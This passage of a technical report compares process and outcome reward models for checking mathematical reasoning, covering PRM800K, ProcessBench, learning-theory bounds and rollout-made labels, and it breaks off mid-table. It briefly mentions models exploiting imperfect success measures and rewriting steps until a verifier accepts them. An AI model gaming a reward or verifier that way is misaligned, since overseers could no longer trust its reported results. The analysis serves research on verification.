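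Lightman and colleagues also printed some of their PRM's mistakes, including four wrong solutions that it accepted. Each contains a step that looks reasonable unless the reader redoes the calculation. In one problem, Alice and Bob exchange coloured balls. The solution counted five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour, but Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from when he returns one, so there are ten. Another solution gave a sequence's period as 12 terms instead of 10. A third combined the terms on one side of an equation but left the other side unchanged. A fourth left out the leading zeros in a repeating decimal.

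On one trigonometry problem, the generator was right in about one of every thousand attempts, yet the PRM ranked a correct solution first among all 1,860. This is a hand-picked example, so it is weak evidence of typical performance. "Let's Verify Step by Step" cites such cases as a sign that the generator had not simply memorised the test problems. Memorisation was possible because people discuss MATH problems online, but it should have affected all three methods about equally.

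### Three kinds of label on the same solutions

The small-scale experiment was designed to separate the effects that the large one mixed together. The researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator, labelled the same solutions in three ways, and trained a separate verifier on each set of labels. They used the large PRM to label the solutions because human labels would have cost too much.

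| Labels | How they work | Flawed shirt solution |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, from the large PRM | Each step up to the first one the PRM rejects | Wrong at line 1 |
| Whole solution, from the large PRM | Correct only if the PRM accepts every step | Wrong |
| Whole solution, from the answer key | Correct if the final answer matches | Correct |

The last column assumes that the large PRM detects the error in "25% of 40 is 15". A step counted as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of a negative label. The researchers set this threshold low because the PRM tended to rate steps too favourably.

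Each small verifier then chose from 500 solutions per problem. Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came next and were noticeably better than labels from the answer key.

Both kinds of whole-solution label give one verdict per solution, but one comes from checking the final answer and the other from the large PRM. The large PRM rejects many solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, so the performance gap between models trained on these two kinds of label mainly reflects the harm done by false positives. The step labels and the PRM's whole-solution labels come from the same judgements, so the gap between models trained on those reflects the benefit of knowing where the error is. Both gaps were clear. An ORM is therefore limited partly by bad labels, which a better judge could fix without labelling individual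 steps, and partly by the lack of information about where solutions go wrong.

The separation is imperfect. The large PRM also accepts some wrong-answer solutions that the answer key would reject, so the gap between the two whole-solution labels is the harm from false positives minus the harm from the PRM's mistakes. Also, the small verifiers learned from the large PRM, whose step judgements may be more consistent, and so easier to imitate, than those of a group of people.

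Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's whole-solution labels the fairer baseline for outcome supervision, on the grounds that MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of false positives, but they leave readers to decide. I think the fairer baseline depends on the use, because developers who have only an answer key will get its false positives whether or not those count as part of outcome supervision.

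### Choosing which solutions to label

Showing labellers the solutions most likely to fool the current verifier is a form of active learning, in which a model helps to choose its own training examples. Lightman and colleagues estimated the benefit with the small models. They trained a PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each. Of the solutions they selected for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the remaining solutions.

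The researchers compared the slopes of lines fitted to the results and estimated that actively choosing which solutions to label was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random ones. A labelling team would need to read about 38 solutions instead of 100. The largest actively chosen training set performed slightly worse than the fitted line predicted. It used 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem, and the researchers suspect that such a large share left little diversity.

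The estimate comes from small models with labels from the large PRM, so the saving in human labour could be different. It also excludes any effect of retraining the PRM between rounds of human labelling, as the team did when building PRM800K. When they tried retraining the selecting model in the small-scale experiment, the process was unstable and the resulting verifiers were no better.

This selection method needs an answer key to find the wrong answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, instead selected solutions by the PRM's uncertainty, which requires no answer key. They gave the PRM several output layers, each making its own prediction. They sent a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted mistake, the average prediction was uncertain or the predictions disagreed. A stronger reasoning model then supplied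 the labels. In a test on 100,000 solutions, they matched the performance of full labelling with half the labels.

### Newer exams

Lightman and colleagues tested whether the large verifiers worked on unfamiliar material, using questions from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take for college-level courses at school, and from the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. The exams were newer than the models' pretraining data. Each method chose from 100 solutions per problem.

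| Exam | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but the rows of its table add up to 234, and the overall figures for the PRM and majority voting fit the larger number.

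The ORM did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams. Its overall lead over voting comes entirely from the AMC competitions, which are the closest of these exams to MATH. The PRM beat both on every exam, and its lead over the ORM was smallest on the AMC problems (4.1 points) and largest in calculus (17.8 points). We would expect this pattern if the ORM had learned to recognise good solutions to MATH problems in particular, while the PRM had learned something more general about good steps.

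The exam results are the paper's best evidence for the generalisation claim, but the numbers are small, and in calculus the two verifiers differ by only eight problems. These are also the same large verifiers as before, with the same mismatched training data, so the PRM might generalise better because it trained on harder and more deceptive solutions rather than because its labels were finer. The small-scale experiment could have settled this, but "Let's Verify Step by Step" reports no results on these exams for the small verifiers.

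"Let's Verify Step by Step" claims only that the PRM can tolerate a modest change of material. Chemistry and physics exams, like competition mathematics, consist largely of short problems with definite answers. Lee and colleagues compared verifiers across 14 domains, including law and medicine, and found that standard PRMs and ORMs performed about equally well, although a language model produced the step labels in that study.

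### Why step labels helped

Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's success to easier credit assignment. An ORM's training labels mark a solution as wrong without locating the mistake, so the model has to infer where it is. On hard problems, most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so marking another one as wrong adds little information. Step labels show which step contains the first mistake and how much of the solution was correct before it.

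The small-scale experiment supports this explanation, because step labels beat whole-solution labels from the same judge. The results by difficulty fit it less well, because the PRM had an advantage in all five difficulty groups. If the problem were mainly that wrong answers are uninformative on hard problems, the advantage might be expected to appear mostly there. The explanation could still hold, because a verifier trains on all the problems together, and what it learns about bad steps from the hard ones should also help it with the easy ones.

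*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* compared a PRM with an ORM, using only the PRM's last-step score to choose between solutions. Used this way, a PRM works much like an ORM, yet it still performed better. The advantage must therefore have come from what the PRM learned in training, and the researchers suggest that predicting every step gives the verifier a better internal representation of the solution.

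The OpenAI team also points to training data to explain why DeepMind had found so little difference. Their study used a more capable model, harder problems and much more step supervision than DeepMind's. They rule out the need for a more capable model, since their small models also benefited from step labels, and give most weight to the amount of step supervision. In their small-scale experiment, training on a few solutions with step labels worked about as well as training on many with outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison DeepMind made. With more step labels, the PRM did better.

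This reconciles the two results, but it doesn't rule out problem difficulty as a cause, because Lightman and colleagues did not repeat their experiment on GSM8K. An ORM trained on grade-school arithmetic already agreed well with human step labels, so a PRM would have little to add, however many labels it was trained on.

### Right answers as a measure of a step checker

The paper's headline results all measure how often the chosen solution has the right final answer. A verifier would get full credit for choosing the flawed shirt solution, and no credit for rejecting it in favour of a sound-looking solution with the wrong answer. The paper has no equivalent of the trace error rate that Uesato and colleagues measured, so it does not establish how often the PRM's chosen solutions were sound.

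In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen group show how much the two measures can differ. They trained a seven-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to choose among eight solutions to each problem in seven sets. It averaged 64.9%, against 66.2% for majority voting. The conditions were quite different from OpenAI's, so this is not clearly a failure to reproduce the OpenAI result. The verifier used much less compute and judged another model's solutions. It also had little room to improve the score, since a perfect choice among the eight would have reached only 74.7%.

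The same PRM did much better at finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, its F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, was 56.5. PRMs trained on three sets of machine-made labels scored between 28.9 and 46.5, although one of them was the best of the four at choosing right answers. The human-labelled PRM also led on olympiad problems, even though its labels covered only MATH.

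Zhang and colleagues argue that judging PRMs by the final answers of the solutions they select can favour lax PRMs over strict ones. A PRM that is strict about reasoning will sometimes reject a solution that reached the right answer through a wrong step, which can lower its measured accuracy, while a lax PRM is not penalised for accepting it. They also found that many PRMs had to some extent turned into answer checkers, giving their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

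The PRM trained on PRM800K's human step labels was also unreliable at finding wrong steps in solutions with right answers. In ProcessBench, it found the mistake in only 38.2% of such solutions on average. It still did better than every other publicly available PRM in the comparison except the Qwen team's own. Most of its training solutions had wrong answers, so the training data contained relatively few examples of mistakes that an answer check misses.

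### The negative alignment tax

Making an AI system safer can make it less capable or more expensive, a drawback known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is the safer method, and since it also gave better results, they describe its alignment tax as negative. The hope is that developers under pressure to release the most capable model would adopt it without persuasion. OpenAI qualified the claim in its announcement with the words "at least in the math domain".

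The experiments measured only performance. "Let's Verify Step by Step" also argues that step feedback is safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, makes the reasoning easier to interpret, and gives a model less opportunity to exploit an imperfect measure of success. The experiments did not test this argument, because the researchers never trained the generator on the verifier's scores.

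Checking each step costs more money than checking final answers. An answer key labels solutions for almost nothing, whereas PRM800K required people to read tens of thousands of solutions line by line. OpenAI released the labels, so other developers did not have to pay for them, but anyone moving into a new subject would have to collect new ones.

People also disagree about whether the concept of a negative tax makes sense. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that some safety techniques could improve capabilities so much that developers would have to adopt them to remain competitive. One commenter objected that if a laboratory could get the same improvement for less money in another way, the money spent on alignment would still be a tax. Another pointed out that safety work can make AI more useful on average without making safe AI any easier to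 build than dangerous AI. The essay's authors replied to the first commenter that an alignment technique might sometimes be the cheapest way to improve a capability, and they accepted the second commenter's point.

Whether process supervision is such a technique depends on the size of its performance advantage, and later figures are less favourable than OpenAI's. When Zhang and colleagues compared 72-billion-parameter verifiers on the seven sets of problems, a PRM averaged 69.3% and an ORM 68.9%. The PRM was much better at locating errors, with an F1 score of 78.3 compared with the ORM's 38.9. The two were trained on different data, so this is not a controlled comparison either. But a developer who cared only about right answers would have had little reason to prefer the PRM.

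## What learning theory says about step labels

Lightman and colleagues argued that step labels make credit assignment easier. Step labels carry more information than final-answer labels, but that does not guarantee that models trained on them will generalise better. Theorists have found some settings where final results are almost as useful as step labels, and others where they are far less useful.

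### Counting the bits

Information theory measures the information in a label by how hard the label is to predict. A label that takes its possible values with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on carries an average of Σ *pᵢ* log₂(1/*pᵢ*) bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a label that never varies carries none.

Suppose that 90% of a model's ten-step solutions are wrong, and that the first error is equally likely to be at any step. Ignoring false positives, an outcome label has two values, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1:

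0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits.

A label that marks the first error has eleven values: ten positions with probability 0.09 each, and "no error" with probability 0.1:

10 × 0.09 × log₂(1/0.09) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 3.127 + 0.332 ≈ 3.46 bits.

The first-error label carries about seven times as much information. The whole difference comes from the position of the error, which only wrong solutions have, so it shrinks as the model improves:

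| Share of solutions that are wrong | Outcome label | First-error label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 2.66 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.80 bits |

It would also shrink if errors clustered at particular steps. If the first error always came at step 3, its position would add nothing.

The number of bits in a label measures how unpredictable it is, not how useful it is. If annotators added a random four-digit number to every solution, each label would gain 13.3 bits without helping a model learn to reason. Disagreement between annotators about where an error lies also makes labels harder to predict, which increases the information calculated by the formula.

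Even when the bits are useful, counting them gives only the minimum number of labels needed. Identifying the right verifier among a million candidates takes about 20 bits, which requires at least 43 outcome labels or 6 first-error labels. Two verifiers can also agree on every step of every training problem but disagree on unfamiliar problems. No label on the training problems, however detailed, can then distinguish between them.

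### Working out step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether learning from outcomes needs fundamentally more data than learning from steps. They used the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. At each of *H* steps, an agent in state *s* takes an action *a* and earns a reward *r*\*(*s*, *a*). The sequence of all states and actions is called a trajectory, τ. Process data include the reward at every step, while outcome data include only the total, *R*. Both kinds of data are "offline", meaning that an existing policy (a rule for choosing actions), π_off, produced them and the learner cannot collect more.

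Their method turns outcome data into process data. The learner picks the candidate reward function whose predicted totals are closest to the recorded totals in squared error. It uses this function, *r̂*, to fill in the missing step rewards in a second batch of data, and can then run any algorithm that requires step rewards.

Restaurant bills that list the dishes but give only the total price are similar. With enough bills for varied meals, a reader can work out most of the dish prices. But if every meal has one starter and one main course, adding 1 to every starter price and subtracting 1 from every main course price fits the bills equally well. The individual prices are then wrong, but they still predict the total for any other meal of one starter and one main course.

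The difficulty is that the learner wants to evaluate a new policy, π, which may behave quite differently from π_off. Errors that cancel in the old trajectories might not cancel in the new ones. Theorists therefore assume some degree of coverage, meaning that the old data include enough of what the new policy does. There are two ways to measure it:

- Trajectory coverage is the largest ratio between the probability of a whole trajectory under π and its probability under π_off.
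- State-action coverage, *C*, is the largest such ratio for a single action in a single state.

Large values mean poor coverage. For example, suppose a task has ten steps with two choices at each, and the state records only the step number. The old policy chooses at random with equal probability, and the new one always takes the first option. The new policy takes that option twice as often as the old one, so *C* is 2. But the old policy produces the new policy's full trajectory only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so the trajectory ratio is 1,024, and it doubles with every extra step. Learning from step rewards requires only state-action coverage. The conventional view was that learning from outcome rewards requires trajectory coverage, which would make it exponentially worse.

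The main technical result, the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma, shows that state-action coverage is enough for both. Write *f*(*s*, *a*) = *r*\*(*s*, *a*) − *r̂*(*s*, *a*) for the error in a step reward, and *f*(τ) for the sum of these errors along a trajectory. Then

E_π[*f*(τ)²] ≲ *H*³ · *C* · E_π_off[*f*(τ)²],

where ≲ hides constants and logarithmic factors. In words, if the learned rewards predict totals well on the old data, they also predict totals well for the new policy, and the price depends only on coverage of single steps.

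The proof has to account for errors that cancel, such as an overestimate of 5 early in a trajectory followed by an underestimate of 5. Consider a state that the old policy visits often. In this model the future depends only on the current state, so trajectories that reach the state by different routes have the same distribution of continuations. If the error accumulated before the state varied a lot between routes, the continuations could not cancel it for every route, and some totals would be visibly wrong. Since the totals are nearly right, the error before any commonly visited state must be almost constant, and so must the error after it. States without this property must be rare in the old data, and the new policy can visit them at most *C* times as often. A trajectory that avoids them cannot build up a large total error.

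The number of trajectories needed to estimate a policy's total reward to within ε therefore grows in proportion to *H*³ · *C* · log(|ℛ|/δ) / ε², where |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in *H*. They suggest that any gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

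Polynomial factors can still be large. *H*³ is 1,000 for ten steps and a million for a hundred. These are upper limits, and the extra data actually needed may be much less, but the guarantee is loose enough that step labels could still save data, as they did in OpenAI's small-scale experiment.

### Which step reward is safe to maximise

The same paper considers a popular way of making step rewards from final answers, which is to run the model many times from a given step and see how often it succeeds. Two natural scores for the step are *Q*, the chance of success after taking it, and the advantage, which is *Q* minus the chance of success just before the step (*V*). Both depend on μ, the policy that finishes the solutions.

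Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage is a valid step reward for every policy μ, and that *Q* is not. To see why, suppose a solver first chooses between two methods. The standard method succeeds 80% of the time whatever the solver does next. The clever method succeeds if the next step is right and fails if it is wrong. Policy μ picks each method half the time and gets the clever method's next step right half the time, so its chance of success at the outset is 0.65.

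| Path | Sum of *Q* | Sum of advantages | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Clever method, right next step | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 | 1 |

Maximising the sum of *Q* selects the worse path because the sum counts a promising position again at every step. Advantages measure only the change at each step, so they always add up to the path's true chance of success minus 0.65. In the paper's counterexample, maximising the sum of *Q* loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

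A false step can have a high advantage when the outcome check looks only at the final answer. Suppose a solver working on the shirt problem from the start of the report forgets the second discount 80% of the time. If the first line is right, the solver usually ends at 30, so the chance of the right answer is 0.2. If the first line is "25% of 40 is 15", forgetting the discount leads to the right answer, 25, so the chance is 0.8. A solver who gets the first line right nine times in ten starts with a chance of 0.26. The advantage is therefore +0.54 for the false line and −0.06 for the true one. Over a whole solution that reaches 25, the advantages sum to 0.74 whether the reasoning is sound or flawed. The theorem still holds, but the reward it supports does not favour sound reasoning.

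### Where the equivalence breaks down

The theorem compares a reward recorded step by step with the same reward recorded only as a total. It does not compare a final-answer check that accepts the flawed shirt solution with a step check that rejects it, because those are different rewards. OpenAI's small-scale experiment found that outcome reward models (ORMs) were hurt both by false positives and by the lack of information about where errors were. The theorem covers only the second problem.

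The bound's application to language models is also doubtful. When a model writes text, each state is everything written so far, so the last state contains the whole trajectory. In the example with ten coin tosses, *C* would then be 1,024 instead of 2, and the advantage of state-action coverage would disappear. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss training on preferences token by token. Their bound is most useful where many histories lead to the same state, as in robotics.

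The theorem addresses how much data the learner needs, but not how much computation. It assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting reward function and then a nearly optimal policy, which is not guaranteed for large neural networks. It also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas RLVR collects new attempts as the model changes.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that gathers its own data. If a coverage condition holds, learning from outcome rewards again takes only polynomially many attempts, at most about *H* times the best comparable bound for step rewards. Their algorithm has to estimate the rewards and the value of future actions together, because a learner that fits the rewards first and explores afterwards may never collect the data that would correct its mistake.

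They also found a family of problems where the equivalence fails. These problems have only two steps, and the learner already knows how actions lead to states. The reward depends on *d* unknown numbers in a fairly simple way. With step rewards, about *d*²/ε² attempts are enough. With only the total reward, any algorithm needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with *d*. Doubling *d* roughly quadruples the first figure and squares the second. An algorithm can exploit the simple form of each step's reward, but adding the rewards together hides that form. The example is artificial, but it rules out any theorem that outcome rewards are always nearly as good as step rewards.

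### Learning to find the first mistake

A separate line of theory deals with training the verifier. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a solution up to some step, and classifies that step as legitimate or not. Running it on each step in order locates the first mistake. The training data are solutions with the first faulty step marked, as in PRM800K.

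Suppose a perfect verifier is somewhere in a finite set of candidates, *H* (here a set, no longer a number of steps). The learner picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training solutions. A candidate that errs on more than a fraction ε of solutions has a chance of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of surviving *n* random ones. Adding up this chance over all the candidates shows that

*n* = (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))

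solutions are enough to get an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates and both ε and δ at 5%, that is 337 solutions. For infinite sets, the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of candidates is, takes the place of ln|*H*|, multiplied by the logarithm of the maximum solution length. Going from ten steps to a hundred therefore only doubles that part of the bound.

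The calculation doesn't use the extra information in a first-error label. The same proof gives the same figure of 337 for a million candidate verifiers that give one verdict per solution and learn from whole-solution labels. The benefit of the finer labels is a more useful verifier, since it has learned to locate the mistake.

This guarantee covers only new solutions from the same source as the training data. If the verifier rejects a model's fourth step, for example, the model can rewrite that step and keep trying until the verifier accepts the solution. That solution has then been selected for passing the verifier, so the 5% figure no longer applies.

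Balcan and colleagues therefore study a stricter goal, a verifier that accepts no faulty solution on most problems. If each problem has only a few model solutions and the training data contain all of them, the number of problems needed still grows with log|*H*|. If there are many correct solutions and the data contain only one, chosen at random, the number can grow with |*H*|, which means a million problems instead of a few hundred. This is because, to be safe, the verifier must reject any step that at least one surviving candidate rejects, and each new example may eliminate only one overcautious candidate.

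*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that solutions come from a fixed source. Solutions arrive one at a time and may depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts. After each verdict, an expert reveals where the first mistake was. The measure is now the total number of wrong verdicts, however many solutions the verifier sees. The verifier makes a soundness mistake when it places the first error too late or misses it, and a completeness mistake when it places the error too early or flags a correct solution.

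Letting the candidates vote keeps the total low, because every mistake eliminates at least half of them. Forbidding soundness mistakes altogether can be ruinous, but allowing even one helps enormously. For a million candidates, the paper's formula gives these limits:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Limit on all mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Such a verifier can greatly improve a weak model. Suppose a model has an even chance of writing a correct next step whenever the earlier steps are correct. It completes a ten-step solution correctly about once in 1,024 attempts, so a final-answer check would need about that many full solutions to find a correct one. A perfect step verifier that allows up to ten tries at each step would produce a correct solution 99% of the time, after about 20 tries in total. A learned verifier helps less, and its soundness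 mistakes determine how often wrong solutions get through.

It matters whether such a verifier encounters its own mistakes during training. The paper constructs a case in which a verifier learns only from interactions between the model and an expert. Once in use, the verifier wrongly rejects a good step, and the model responds with a kind of solution that was rare in training. With the same amount of data, this verifier's rate of soundness mistakes can be higher than that of a verifier trained with its own mistakes, by a factor proportional to the VC dimension.

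Both papers assume that a checker can judge each step from only the problem and the steps before it. This suits arithmetic, where the checker can object to a solution that leaves out the shirt's second discount as soon as it states a final price. It suits strategy less well, since a valid step may lead nowhere. Balcan and colleagues note that their results on improving a weak model are most relevant when the expert judges progress as well as validity. They also assume that one of the candidates agrees with the expert on every step, which is a strong assumption where experts disagree.

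### Right answers from wrong concepts

In the restaurant example, the learner could predict every bill and still have the prices wrong. The same problem can occur in neuro-symbolic systems, where a neural network turns raw input such as an image into concepts, and fixed logical rules turn the concepts into an answer. Training usually checks only the answer. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed what they call reasoning shortcuts, where the answers are right but the concepts are wrong.

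*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), gives a small example. A network identifies the two binary digits in a picture, and a rule outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| Digits in the picture | Right answer | Reports that give the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
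| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |

There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign one of the four reports to each of the four pictures. Two reports fit each answer, so 2⁴ = 16 assignments give the right answer for every picture, but 15 of those misread at least one picture. Labels on the digits themselves leave only the correct assignment. Picking it out of 256 takes 8 bits. The four answers supply 4 bits and the four pairs of digit labels supply all 8, so in this example the digit labels add exactly the 4 bits that the answers leave out.

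More data of the same kind cannot help, because training already includes every possible input. Unlike the shirt shortcut, which fails as soon as the price changes, a reasoning shortcut can work perfectly on its own task and fail when another task uses the same concepts. In the researchers' driving example, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights makes the car stop every time it should. If engineers then put the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians during emergencies.

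This is compatible with the near-equivalence Jia and colleagues proved, because their guarantee is about total reward. Marconato and colleagues likewise say that reasoning shortcuts do no harm when all that matters is that predictions are accurate and follow the rules. People need step labels when they want to read the intermediate concepts or use them elsewhere.

The argument applies only partly to language models. A neuro-symbolic system computes its answer from its concepts by a fixed rule, but a language model may not get its answer from the steps it writes. And because a language model has already learned from human writing what "red light" means, it is less likely to swap two concepts completely.

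Final answers are sometimes enough to identify the correct assignment. In the example, if the same network reads each digit separately, only the correct assignment and one that swaps 0 and 1 throughout fit the answers. If the rule also gives the sum of the digits instead of whether they differ, only the correct assignment fits. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the ambiguity to symmetries in the rules, such as when swapping two concepts doesn't change any answer.

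Reasoning shortcuts also occur in practice. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three types of system to add two handwritten digits, with every combination of digits in the training data. Among the runs that predicted the sums almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the type of system. No such run learned a shortcut when the systems processed each digit separately.

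Training a system on a second task with the same digits can replace concept labels. On a small set of digit pairs, systems that learned only to add scored about 0 out of 100 for recognising the digits. Systems that learned to add and multiply the same pairs scored between 98 and 100, without any digit labels.

Concept labels helped less on real driving scenes, which involve 21 concepts. They raised the score for recognising concepts from 39.4 to 60.5, but the score for choosing the right action fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The proof that concept labels rule out every incorrect assignment assumes that the labels are complete and accurate. In the driving data, however, annotators often marked the concepts that justify a left turn as absent when they were present, and the systems learned to do the same.

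## Step labels made by machines, inside and outside mathematics

Few research groups could pay for human step labels on the scale of PRM800K, so from late 2023 many had machines label the steps. Some had a model finish a partial solution many times and scored the latest step by the share of attempts that reached the right answer. Others asked a strong model to read the steps and point to the mistake. In mathematics, formal tools can also supply labels. Machine labels made PRMs much cheaper to train but brought back some of the errors that step labels were supposed to remove.

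### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, counted a step as good if it could still lead to the right answer. Their method needs a problem with a known answer and a model's solution to it. For each step, a second model, the completer, reads the solution up to that point and writes several different endings. Researchers call each complete continuation a rollout. A program compares the final answer of every rollout with the answer key, and one of two rules turns the results into a label:

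- The soft rule gives the share of rollouts that reach the right answer.
- The hard rule gives 1 if at least one rollout reaches it, and 0 if none does.

The shirt costs 40, with 25% off and then a further 5 off. Suppose a solution begins "25% of 40 is 15", and the completer writes eight rollouts from there. Five subtract the 15 and the 5 and end at 20. The other three reach the right answer, 25, two because they leave out the second discount and one because it corrects the 15 to 10. If the first line had been right and two of the eight rollouts had still left out the second discount, six would have reached 25.

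| First line | Rollouts that end at 25 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of 40 is 10 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 25% of 40 is 15 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |

The hard rule gives both lines the same label. The soft rule separates them, but only because this completer is fairly good at the problem. On a harder problem, a sound step might also lead to the right answer in three of eight rollouts.

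Rollout labels therefore have the same false positives as outcome supervision, but for individual steps. Two of the three successful rollouts contain a second mistake that cancels the first, and comparing their answers with the answer key cannot reveal this. The problem is greatest for solutions that already end in the right answer. Such a solution shows that the answer can be reached from each of its steps, so the completer will often reach it too, and the hard rule will tend to pass every line. All three lines of the flawed shirt solution would get a 1, so the labels would add no information beyond the answer-key check.

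Wang and colleagues accepted some of this kind of noise so that they could label more solutions. They sampled 15 solutions to each training problem from each of two models and ran eight rollouts from every step. This gave them about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They trained a PRM on the hard labels and an ORM on whether final answers matched the answer key. They then used each to pick one of 256 solutions to every problem in the set of 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had used.

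| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM trained on rollout labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

The PRM's lead over the ORM was smaller on GSM8K, between 0.7 and 1.4 points, which fits the earlier findings that step labels add little on easy arithmetic. The PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data, and to a mismatch between the solutions in PRM800K, which a GPT-4 model generated, and the ones their verifiers had to judge. On a Hungarian school-leaving exam with 33 questions, the solutions the PRM chose earned 9 more marks out of 100 than those the ORM chose.

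To measure the quality of the labels themselves, they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time when a 70-billion-parameter completer wrote four rollouts per step. With more rollouts the agreement fell, which they attributed to false positives. A short calculation supports them. If a single rollout from a wrong step reaches the right answer with probability *p*, the hard rule passes that step with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *N* is the number of rollouts:

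| Chance that one rollout succeeds | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 37.5% | 85% | 98% | over 99% |

The same figures apply to sound steps in problems the completer rarely solves. If it succeeds only 5% of the time from a sound step, all eight rollouts will fail about two times in three, and the rule will label the step bad. With more rollouts, the rule labels fewer sound steps as bad but more wrong steps as good. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew, but verifiers trained on them were no better.

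Larger completers also produced better labels. Labels were much worse when the completer had not trained on the questions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to label new ones.

### Finding the first error

Most of these results count how often a verifier picks a right answer, so they cannot show whether it learned to recognise wrong steps. *ProcessBench*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests this directly. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, a verifier has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero.

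The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they hesitated over olympiad problems until the team gave them reference solutions. Three people read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more readers until three agreed, and it discarded the solution if three never did, which happened with about 30% of solutions. Among the solutions that remained, the first three readers agreed on 95.9% of the sound GSM8K ones but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. Human labels are also least certain on hard problems, and the discarded cases were probably among the hardest.

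Three published PRMs trained on rollout labels averaged between 26.6 and 31.5. General-purpose models that had no training as verifiers, and were only prompted to criticise the solution paragraph by paragraph, often did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9, although Llama-3.1-8B scored only 5.1. The Qwen team suggests that a critic benefits from reasoning in writing before giving a verdict.

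The team also gives two reasons to expect poor results from rollout labels. The labels depend on the model that writes the rollouts, so they may not suit other models' solutions. On hard problems, models also often reach right answers through wrong steps, which again produces false positives.

### Rollouts, model judges and people

The published PRMs differed in their base models as well as their labels. Zhang and colleagues, also from the Qwen team, removed the difference in base models by training the same seven-billion-parameter model on each of four sets of labels. Two of the sets cover the same 860,000 solutions. They labelled one by running eight rollouts from each step and the other by having a 72-billion-parameter model judge every step.

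| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Right answers, best of 8 | F1, all problems | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts by Wang and colleagues | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
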